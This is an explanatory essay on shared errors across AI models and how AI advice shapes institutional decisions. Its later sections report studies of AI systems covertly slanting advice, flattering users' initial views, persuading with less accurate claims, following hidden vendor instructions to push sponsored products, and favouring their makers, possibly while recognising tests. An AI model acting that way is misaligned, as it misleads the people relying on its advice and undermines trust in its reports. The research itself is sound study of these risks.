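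This test avoids the problem with Spiro's measure because each judge is either right or wrong. But it depends on the reference labels for which answer is better, and a few mistaken labels can make accurate judges' errors look highly correlated. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently errs on 4% of pairs. Each judge then disagrees with about 8% of the labels, roughly as in the study. When a label is wrong, both judges in a pair are usually right and so are both counted as wrong, which makes their errors seem to have a correlation of about 0.46. For the smaller models, Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference, but those models made so many real errors that a few false ones had little effect.

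Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation between leading models stayed almost the same. But they estimated difficulty from the smaller models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' errors. The smaller models were therefore a poor guide to what is hard for leading models, so the result is only weak evidence against the objection raised by Jo and colleagues.

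A more independent panel of models can be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority vote was 91.5% accurate. The majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 93.3% accurate, even though the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how accuracy and independence combine. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

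*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both then accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from a different family might cut the correlation to 0.26, and the share that both accept to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% would lower that share to 6.8%.

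Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models from five families, using both the models' internal signals and their written answers. With one method of reading the internal signals, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared false acceptances rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second supplier is therefore a weak safeguard if its model is less accurate.

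Average correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once. Suppose a test has four equally common kinds of question. Models A, B and C all fail on the first kind, only A fails on the second, only B on the third, and only C on the fourth. Each model fails on 50% of questions, and any two fail together on 25%, as they would if their failures were independent. But all three also fail together on 25% of questions, twice the 12.5% that would be expected if their failures were independent, and comparing the models two at a time can't detect this.

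Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same kind of gap in tests of 67 models from 21 providers. In a mathematics test, all 67 failed the same 5.2% of questions, about two and a half times the 2.1% implied by the correlations between pairs of models. Chen compares this with the models used to price CDOs, which also understated how often many loans would default together. The mathematics result rests on only 17 questions, but the gap also appeared in a test of computer code.

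Multiple-choice tests hide joint failures, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it. If 67 models each had an independent one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, at least one would almost always be right. When Chen replaced multiple-choice science questions with the same questions in free-response form, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. When a council asks a model for ways to close a budget gap, the model likewise has no list from which to guess an option it would otherwise miss.

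### Thirty copies of one model

Even copies of the same model don't always agree. *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated a fund in which 30 AI investors had to choose whether to withdraw their money or leave it in. Withdrawals force the fund to sell investments at a loss, which hurts those who stay.

Suppose the economy is moderately strong, at 0.6 on the paper's scale. An investor who withdraws gets 1 for certain. One who stays gets 1.20 if nobody else withdraws, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. The best choice therefore depends on what the investor expects the others to do, as it does anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.77 on the scale. Below that range everybody should withdraw, and above it everybody should stay.

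*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of AI investor that choose whether to stay in a fund or withdraw. One is a simple learning algorithm that tries both actions many times and favours whichever has earned more. The other is a language model, DeepSeek's R1, that reasons from a written description of the situation. The simple learners all acted alike, and when the fund could default, they withdrew even in a strong economy. Staying through a default had left them with nothing, so they rarely tried it again. The paper compares this with a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

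The language models never withdrew when the economy was strong. But in the middle range some withdrew and others stayed, even though all 30 were the same model with the same instructions and a setting that minimised randomness. Some predicted that the rest would stay and some that the rest would withdraw, and neither prediction was unreasonable. Tiny numerical differences between runs were apparently enough to change a model's decision.

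Their reasoning became more uniform when each investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the economy's strength. In one such test, all 30 concluded that an investor should withdraw if its estimate fell below a certain level. Their choices still split 14 to 16, but only because their estimates differed.

Real banks also have private information, so this version is probably closer to how they would use a shared model. Their decisions could look healthily varied even if all the banks followed the same rule, and the variety would offer little protection if that rule contained an error. The simulations used only one language model, so they can't show whether models from different companies would have followed the same rule.

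### What institutions would need to measure

None of these studies measured whether models leave out the same options or overlook the same risks in open-ended advice, which is what matters most to the council or the bank. An institution could test this on its own past cases by giving each model the original documents, asking for options or risks in free text, and having specialists mark what was missing. Running each model several times would show which omissions happen by chance and which happen every time.

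The institution should then count how often all the models leave out the same thing. Suppose three models each omit refinancing from 30% of their answers. If the omissions are independent, a council that asks all three will miss the option 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If the models omit it in the same cases, the council will miss it 30% of the time, as often as if it subscribed to only one model.

Human specialists should work through the same cases without AI to provide the missing baseline. If they also overlook refinancing, the option is hard to spot, but if most of them list it, the models share a weakness that human review could correct. The test should also include models with different origins, since Jo and colleagues showed that similarity can go undetected when all the models in a group are alike.

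Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues present a model with two opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. A bank could ask separately whether loan A is riskier than loan B and whether it is not. If two models answer yes to both questions, both must have made an error on that pair. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

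The remedy for shared errors depends on their cause. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by gaps in the data. Retraining a model can fix the first kind but not the second. Suppose 1% of good borrowers belong to an unusual group, and five lenders train their models on one shared sample of 100 borrowers. The sample has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case all five models may reject the group's members. If each lender had its own sample of 100, the chance that all five samples missed the group would be only 0.7%.

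Few institutions could do all of this alone. If all the models fail together on 5% of cases, a bank with 50 test cases will see only two or three such failures, too few to estimate the rate or to tell whether a new version has changed it. Even Chen's 330 mathematics questions only narrowed the estimate to between 3% and 8%. A bank also doesn't know which models its competitors use, so it can test whether its own suppliers' models fail together but not whether those used across the whole market would.

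## How an AI answer changes what people decide

An error that several models share does harm only if people act on it, and a council's finance officer could disregard a slanted answer. Experiments with members of the public, doctors and judges have measured how far people resist such answers. An AI answer can influence a reader through the facts it selects, the options it lists, the order it puts them in, the defaults it sets, or the wording of a draft that the reader edits. Answers often combine several of these influences, some much easier to notice than others.

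### The facts selected

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans to act as a mayor dividing leftover funds among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. About half were Republicans and half Democrats. Each proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and made a final decision. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to lean liberal or conservative, while a control group talked to a neutral one.

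People moved towards the chatbot's position even when it conflicted with their party's. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave most of that money to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. In a £6 million budget, the Democrats' cuts would move about £500,000.

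The biased chatbots differed from the neutral one in which aspects of the budget they brought up, such as the safety of citizens or a more equitable society. Their persuasion techniques were not significantly different, so a reader watching for pushy language would have found little difference. About 54% of the people who talked to a biased chatbot recognised the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them, although the sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

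Deliberate persuasion also works better when a model concentrates on facts and evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for set positions in conversations with 76,977 British adults. Models with a basic instruction to persuade moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

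A bank's assistant isn't normally told to persuade, so these figures are a better guide to what models can do than to what they usually do. But they suggest that a briefing full of evidence can sway a committee even if some of the evidence is wrong.

Professionals respond to evidence in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

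When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer were much more likely to give it up if they found the AI's sources convincing. They gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so a plausible wrong answer may have made its sources look better, rather than the other way round. Either way, the citations did not reliably help them reject wrong answers.

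### The options listed

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a list of options is less likely to mislead than a single recommendation, since a list leaves the reader to choose. In the study, 228 American critical care physicians each chose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A specialised AI system gave each physician one of three kinds of advice on all but one case, which the physician handled unaided. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

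| What the physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice, but physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given a list of options to avoid. The single recommendation was often poor. Physicians who saw a poor one frequently chose a similar treatment, with a little more or less fluid or medication, and those choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further from the recommendation. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

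The lists had a different effect. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for physicians who saw no list. The effect was no weaker when the list was bad. Physicians who saw a list of options to avoid also avoided good treatments that the AI had wrongly included.

These physicians already knew the full range of treatments, so they could easily think of one that the AI had left out. The council that never hears about refinancing is in a worse position. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes the same problem among people who wrote with an opinionated assistant. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they could consider.

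### Order and defaults

A suggested answer also acts as a default, because a busy reader can leave it in place. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

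The sepsis physicians resisted poor recommendations much better than the radiologists did. One possible reason is that the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. If so, people may scrutinize a reliable model less when it makes a mistake, just as they scrutinized the rating agencies less after decades of reasonable corporate ratings.

Whether the person or the AI gives an opinion first may matter less than expected. *From tool to teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), compared doctors who received the AI's opinion first with those who received it second. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both groups diagnosed cases better than doctors with conventional resources. But accuracy can improve on average and still fall in the cases where the AI is wrong, which are the ones that matter for a shared error.

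### The wording of a draft

An early experiment suggests that AI drafts can influence the staff who edit them, even though staff can change anything they dislike. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set it to suggest text arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad.

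People whose AI assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect was smaller but still present among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

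The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% of people who agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

Two later experiments, with 2,582 participants, found the same shift in opinion on a wider set of issues. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, suggestions that appeared while people wrote had more influence than similar suggestions shown as ordinary text, so the information in them can't explain the whole effect. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who worked on the study, notes in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users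 think about important topics* that Gmail and Google Docs already offer suggestions as people write.

The researchers built in the slant in all these writing experiments, so the results show what a slanted assistant can do, not how slanted commercial assistants are. But an unintended slant could work the same way, and would be harder to find because nobody chose it.

### When rewording the question changes the advice

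People choose differently when a problem is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved, and so do some models. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested models on high-stakes decisions, each worded in three ways, with one version neutral, one describing gains and one describing losses. For example, a 90% chance of repayment is the same as a 10% chance of default. In 32% of 6,644 cases, the models' advice changed between "yes", "uncertain" and "no" when the wording changed from gains to losses.

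Models rarely switched directly from "yes" to "no". In 1,301 cases they went from "uncertain" to "no", and in 681 from "yes" to "uncertain". These smaller shifts can still settle a decision, since a loan officer may investigate further after reading "uncertain" but stop after reading "no".

Giving a model more information does not reliably stop the wording of a question from changing its choice. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models and Human Decision Makers* (2026) let six models read up to four cards of background facts before they chose between a safe option and a gamble. The difference in choices between the gain and loss wordings fell to within 10 percentage points in only 6 of 18 comparisons, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues in which such wording largely did not affect reasoning models,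 which work through a problem before answering. Because results differ between models, institutions need to test the particular model they use.

Some models also lean towards one answer however a question is worded. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, found that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Such a model could answer "no" both when a council asks "Should we sell the depot?" and when it asks "Should we keep the depot?", so its advice would depend on the wording. The council can detect this bias by asking both questions.

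Some changes of wording don't matter. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models allocating healthcare usually chose the random option, whether it was worded as "decide randomly", "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". They chose it less often when it was worded as "decline to choose", which arguably describes a different action.

Labels can also influence how a model analyses data. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave four AI agents the same medical data, with the exposure labelled as a vaccine, "Exposure X" or alcohol. The exposure had no real effect. Each agent analysed the data 50 times under each label. The table shows how often each agent wrongly concluded that the exposure was harmful.

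| Agent | Vaccine | Exposure X | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 26% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 40% | 32% |

The right statistical adjustment would have shown no effect under any label, even though it is reasonable to suspect alcohol of harm more readily than a vaccine. A different adjustment could make the exposure look harmful, so the agents, like the rating analysts Raghavan described, could choose a method that confirmed an expectation. Three of the four erred most often when the label fitted a common belief.

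Sensitivity to wording could make shared advice more varied or less. If staff at 200 lenders all phrase their questions differently, they will get different answers, even from one model. If the lenders all buy software that asks the model the question in a fixed form, they will share the wording as well as the model. A vendor that changed "likelihood of repayment" to "likelihood of default" could make the advice more cautious at every client on the same day.

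### From one reader to an institution

Few important decisions depend on one person. An analyst's paper goes to a manager and perhaps a committee. Each stage may dilute a model's influence, but whether a committee does so depends on how many of its members have read the same answer.

Suppose five people vote on a borderline loan, and each would approve it with probability 0.5. If one member reads an AI answer that raises their probability to 0.6, the chance that a majority approves rises only from 50% to about 54%, so voting filters out most of the influence. But if the answer goes into the committee's papers and raises all five members' probabilities to 0.6, a majority approves about 68% of the time, assuming they still vote independently. Voting then amplifies a 10-point shift in each member into an 18-point shift in the outcome.

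The same effect would widen the swings in approvals among the 200 lenders that shared one adviser. If each lender had a committee of five decide and every member read the adviser's answer, total approvals would cluster around 63 or 137 instead of 80 or 120. Real committees also discuss the case, which may correct the tilt if one member has outside knowledge or reinforce it if nobody does.

Committees often read an AI's words in documents that other people submit. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI writing help changes what readers think an author believes. A manager who reads an analyst's AI-assisted memo may therefore misjudge how strongly the analyst supports a project. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that experts accepted models' suggestions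 with little revision, and that altered headlines could affect a group's decisions.

The largest field trial of professionals took place in Pakistan's trial courts. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on GPT-4 and a library of Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. A second group of 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The control group of 182 took only the general course.

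Courts with more of the trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly. Opinions by judges with access to the assistant contained more AI-generated text, but Mehmood and colleagues found no decline in quality and little sign of change in gender or religious bias.

The rules judges learned for using JudgeGPT seem to have mattered. Training taught them to verify sources, and it shifted their use of the tool from open legal questions towards editing and summarising. Judges asked it to evaluate a decision or draft its reasoning in only about a fifth of requests, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

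This is encouraging evidence about productivity, but it doesn't show whether the judges came to overlook the same things. Every judge with access used the same assistant with the same hidden instructions. If they all stopped considering an argument, quality scores and appeal rates would not reveal the omission, particularly if the lawyers and the appeal judges had not thought of the argument either.

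In one clinical trial, a model's framing seems not to have influenced doctors at all. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that prepared a report for the doctor before a consultation. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The test looked for systematic differences, so it could have missed occasional cases in which the report misled a doctor. The trial is still worth weighing against the laboratory results, because these doctors were seeing real patients and could ask their own questions.

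American federal judges appear to use AI more for legal research than for making decisions. In a survey of 112 of them, more than 60% had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported. Of the judges who used AI, 30% mostly used it for legal research and less than 5% mostly used it to inform or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Legal research can still affect a decision, because it determines which precedents a judge reads.

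The field studies cover only individual professionals. None of these studies followed an AI answer from an analyst's draft through a committee to a vote, and none compared several institutions that used the same model to see whether their decisions became more alike. The estimate that a committee amplifies a tilt comes from a calculation rather than from observing committees.

### What helps at the desk

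Writing down one's own view before seeing the AI's answer, a common recommendation, offers limited protection. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and many still abandoned a correct answer. The would-be mayors also submitted a budget before the chatbot commented on it. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step, so it may have helped somewhat without preventing the errors.

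The method should work better against missing options than against bad arguments, because the reader can combine two lists without choosing between them. If a model omits refinancing from 30% of its answers, a finance officer overlooks it 40% of the time, and the two omissions are independent, the combined list will lack it 12% of the time, compared with 30% for an officer who starts from the model's list and adds nothing.

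It is better to leave the user's initial view out of the prompt. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 decision tasks, found that the model framed its advice to favour the user's initial inclination. A manager who tells a model which project looks best may get that opinion back with better arguments. Institutions could share fewer errors if each received advice that favoured its own view, but that advice would be a poor check on their decisions.

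Warnings have a mixed record. In the 2026 autocomplete experiments, researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion.

A more pointed warning did make a conversation with an AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view. In the control group, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. Among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less.

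Most of the chatbot's influence remained after the warning, and the part that the warning removed was influence towards the experts' position. Warned participants argued more with the chatbot, but they didn't become better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A vaguer notice, which said that AI models can be biased but didn't mention a party, had less effect than the partisan warnings. The disclaimers institutions usually attach to AI tools resemble the vaguer notice.

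An explanation from the AI is not a reliable safeguard either. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when they came with pictures explaining the AI's reasoning.

There is less direct evidence that asking an AI for the opposing case helps. The nearest test is the sepsis experiment, in which physicians who saw several options from one AI system did about as well as those who saw none. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Asking for objections can still expose a weak argument, but the same model writes both sides and may leave the same fact out of each.

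A second model can supply that fact only if it doesn't leave it out too. The leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested made many of the same errors, so agreement between two of them should add little confidence. Disagreement is more informative, as long as the person who wants a particular answer doesn't get to choose which one to use. An institution could require staff to show both answers to a specialist who hasn't yet seen either recommendation.

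## Whose interests can enter an AI provider's answers

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the slant themselves. In ordinary use, it would come either from someone who benefits from it or from the way a company trains its model. The rating agencies' record suggests looking first at who pays the provider.

### Who pays for the answer

Most institutions pay for AI themselves, by subscription or by the amount they use. When a bank asks ChatGPT about a borrower, the bank pays OpenAI for the answer, so the borrower can't take its business elsewhere if the answer describes it as risky. This resembles the investor-pays arrangement for credit ratings, so the central conflict of interest behind the mortgage ratings does not carry over unchanged.

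The investor-pays model had its own conflict of interest, because a fund that owned a bond did not want it downgraded. Clients of AI providers have a similar conflict when they ask about their own plans and hope for approval.

AI providers also have more kinds of income than a small subscription agency such as Egan-Jones. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, products for companies, usage-based access for developers, and advertising. By the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after advertising launched, its revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion.

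### Advertisers and sellers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By late October they were available in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. A labelled ad appears below the answer. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the ad system chooses it based on the conversation and the advertiser's material and bid.

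OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ad system runs separately from the one that writes replies, so an advertising outage doesn't delay answers. The ad system reads the conversation, but by default the chat model does not receive the ad.

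This separation has the same limit as the firewall at ISS. It can keep an advertiser's bid out of an answer, but one company still controls both systems and earns more when people use ChatGPT to choose what to buy. OpenAI says it puts user trust ahead of revenue and doesn't optimise for time spent. These commitments are voluntary, and the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether they will hold once advertising becomes central to the business. OpenAI already changed its rules on who may advertise four times between March and August 2026, and now admits some health and finance advertisers (Southern, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026).

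Ads appear only on the free version and Go, the cheapest paid plan, and Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts have none. But most securities firms in the ESMA survey let employees use public AI tools, so an analyst may be reading an answer from the free version with an ad beneath it.

Commissions can affect an answer more directly. OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and charged merchants a fee on each sale. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. However, when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled the checkout.

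The damage a sponsor could do depends on whether it pays for a position on the screen or for the model's arguments. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested both by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. A fifth of the books had been randomly marked as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one 20% of the time.

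| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

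The detection score is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

Placing sponsored books first in the chat had little effect compared with the search engine, and the difference was not statistically significant. Persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. ChatGPT's ads are closer to placement than to persuasion, so OpenAI will avoid the method that worked best in this experiment if it keeps its promise.

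The warning and the labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, which could have been chance. This result matters for "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI began testing in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, they let someone who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. People who click through know they are talking to a seller, which may make them warier than the readers in the experiment, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on the label alone.

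Choosing a novel is a small decision, and most participants preferred a $1 bonus to the book they had picked. A committee choosing a payroll system would presumably be more careful, but it would also be more likely to rely on a comparison someone else had prepared.

The company that instructs a model may not be the one that built it. A software vendor can build a purchasing assistant on a general-purpose model and add hidden instructions to favour certain suppliers. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models with gentle instructions of this kind, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of that work on 12 models and found a similar rate. It also found that users can counter such instructions with a prompt of about thirty tokens (short pieces of text). The strongest version of the prompt cut sponsored recommendations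 by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero for two OpenAI models.

A table of suppliers probably helps because it puts their prices side by side. It helps less if the vendor has instructed the AI to leave a supplier out, since a table of four suppliers looks complete even if there is a fifth. An ad-free contract with the AI provider does not cover the vendor's instructions, so an institution would have to ask the vendor for them.

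### The provider's own products

A provider can gain from an answer even if nobody pays for it, for example when a client asks which cloud service to buy. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models 20 kinds of programming task, such as storing files or turning speech into text. Each task needed an outside service, and several companies offered a suitable one.

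A model might choose Google's service because it is popular or well documented. To allow for that, Catal and colleagues compared each model with three models whose makers had no known tie to any of the companies offering the services. If a Google model chose Google's service 50% of the time and the other three chose it 35% of the time, the bias would be 15 percentage points.

Six of the ten models with such ties showed a statistically significant bias towards their own company's services or a close partner's. The largest bias was 18.8 points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rose to 39.2 points when the model worked as an agent, building a ten-file project in several steps.

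Early choices also tended to influence later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of its choices in later files, even though those files did unrelated jobs. A bank could therefore end up depending on one supplier without any manager having compared suppliers. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably remove the bias.

Catal and colleagues do not claim that any company intended this. A Google model, for instance, may have learned from more of Google's own code. The comparison with unaffiliated models also can't account for every difference in how well a service suits a task. For the client, the cause matters less than the fact that the results tended to favour the model's maker.

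Names alone can shift a model's judgement. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, told models which product they were, sometimes falsely, and then asked for advice. In one test, GPT-4o rated versions of a proposal for security software on a seven-point scale. The versions differed only in which company's model powered the software.

| What the researchers told GPT-4o it was | Software powered by GPT | Software powered by Gemini |
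|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| Gemini | 5.60 | 5.88 |

The preference followed the name the researchers had assigned, so it did not come from knowing which product was better. Similar results appeared when the models assessed a hospital chatbot and job candidates who had praised one model or another. Telling the models to be neutral barely helped. The differences are small and the models are now old, but a small difference can decide between two close bids.

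*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found comparable effects in newer models. In its experiment, coding agents graded answers that were all written by one model but labelled as the work of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

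A purchasing team can reduce this effect by removing suppliers' names from the bids before a model reads them. Product names and house style may still reveal who a supplier is.

### Advice about the provider itself

That remedy is harder to apply to questions about the AI industry, because the company's name is often part of the question. Betley and colleagues tested prompts in which a user asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years and mentioned a possible investment in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

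Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the conflict had affected its estimate. An investor might reasonably take the disclosure as a sign that the estimate was sound. Many of the biases were small, however. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude first, which probably makes Claude look worse than its rivals.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI companies' models discuss negative news more favourably when it is about their own company. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 differently worded prompts. Other models scored how favourable the answers were. Finke and Casper then adjusted for how bad each story was and how positive each model tended to be in general.

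The scale runs from 0, meaning no favouritism, to 1, meaning that a model is entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no detectable favouritism. At each of the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model showed the least. Newer models may be less biased, or they may be better at recognising a test.

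One prompt contained a news article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. A DeepSeek model had to decide whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. Its answer was no, because the claim was unproven and came from a competitor that was itself facing lawsuits over copyrighted data. Finke and Casper picked this answer as one especially favourable to DeepSeek. An official could not tell from this answer alone whether it was biased, because both of its arguments are defensible and the pattern is visible only across many answers.

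Finke and Casper could not determine the cause. A company might train its models to protect its reputation on purpose, or it might do so by accident, for example by using text that its employees wrote. A model might also develop the tendency in some other way. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should not favor Anthropic's interests when it helps users, but it should also be cautious about actions that could harm Anthropic's reputation.

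Regulators use these companies' models too, so an official may be using a model to summarise responses to a proposed rule that would bind the model's maker. None of these experiments tested a full consultation or a draft law, where the choice of which objections the summary puts first could introduce bias.

Using models from several companies would help with some of these questions but not others. Suppose three AI companies bid for a contract, all three bids deserve 70 points, and the buyer averages the scores given by the three companies' models. If each model adds six points to its own maker's bid, each bid averages (76 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 72, and the ranking among the three is fair. But a fourth bidder with no model on the panel, whose bid deserves 71, gets 71 and finishes last instead of first.

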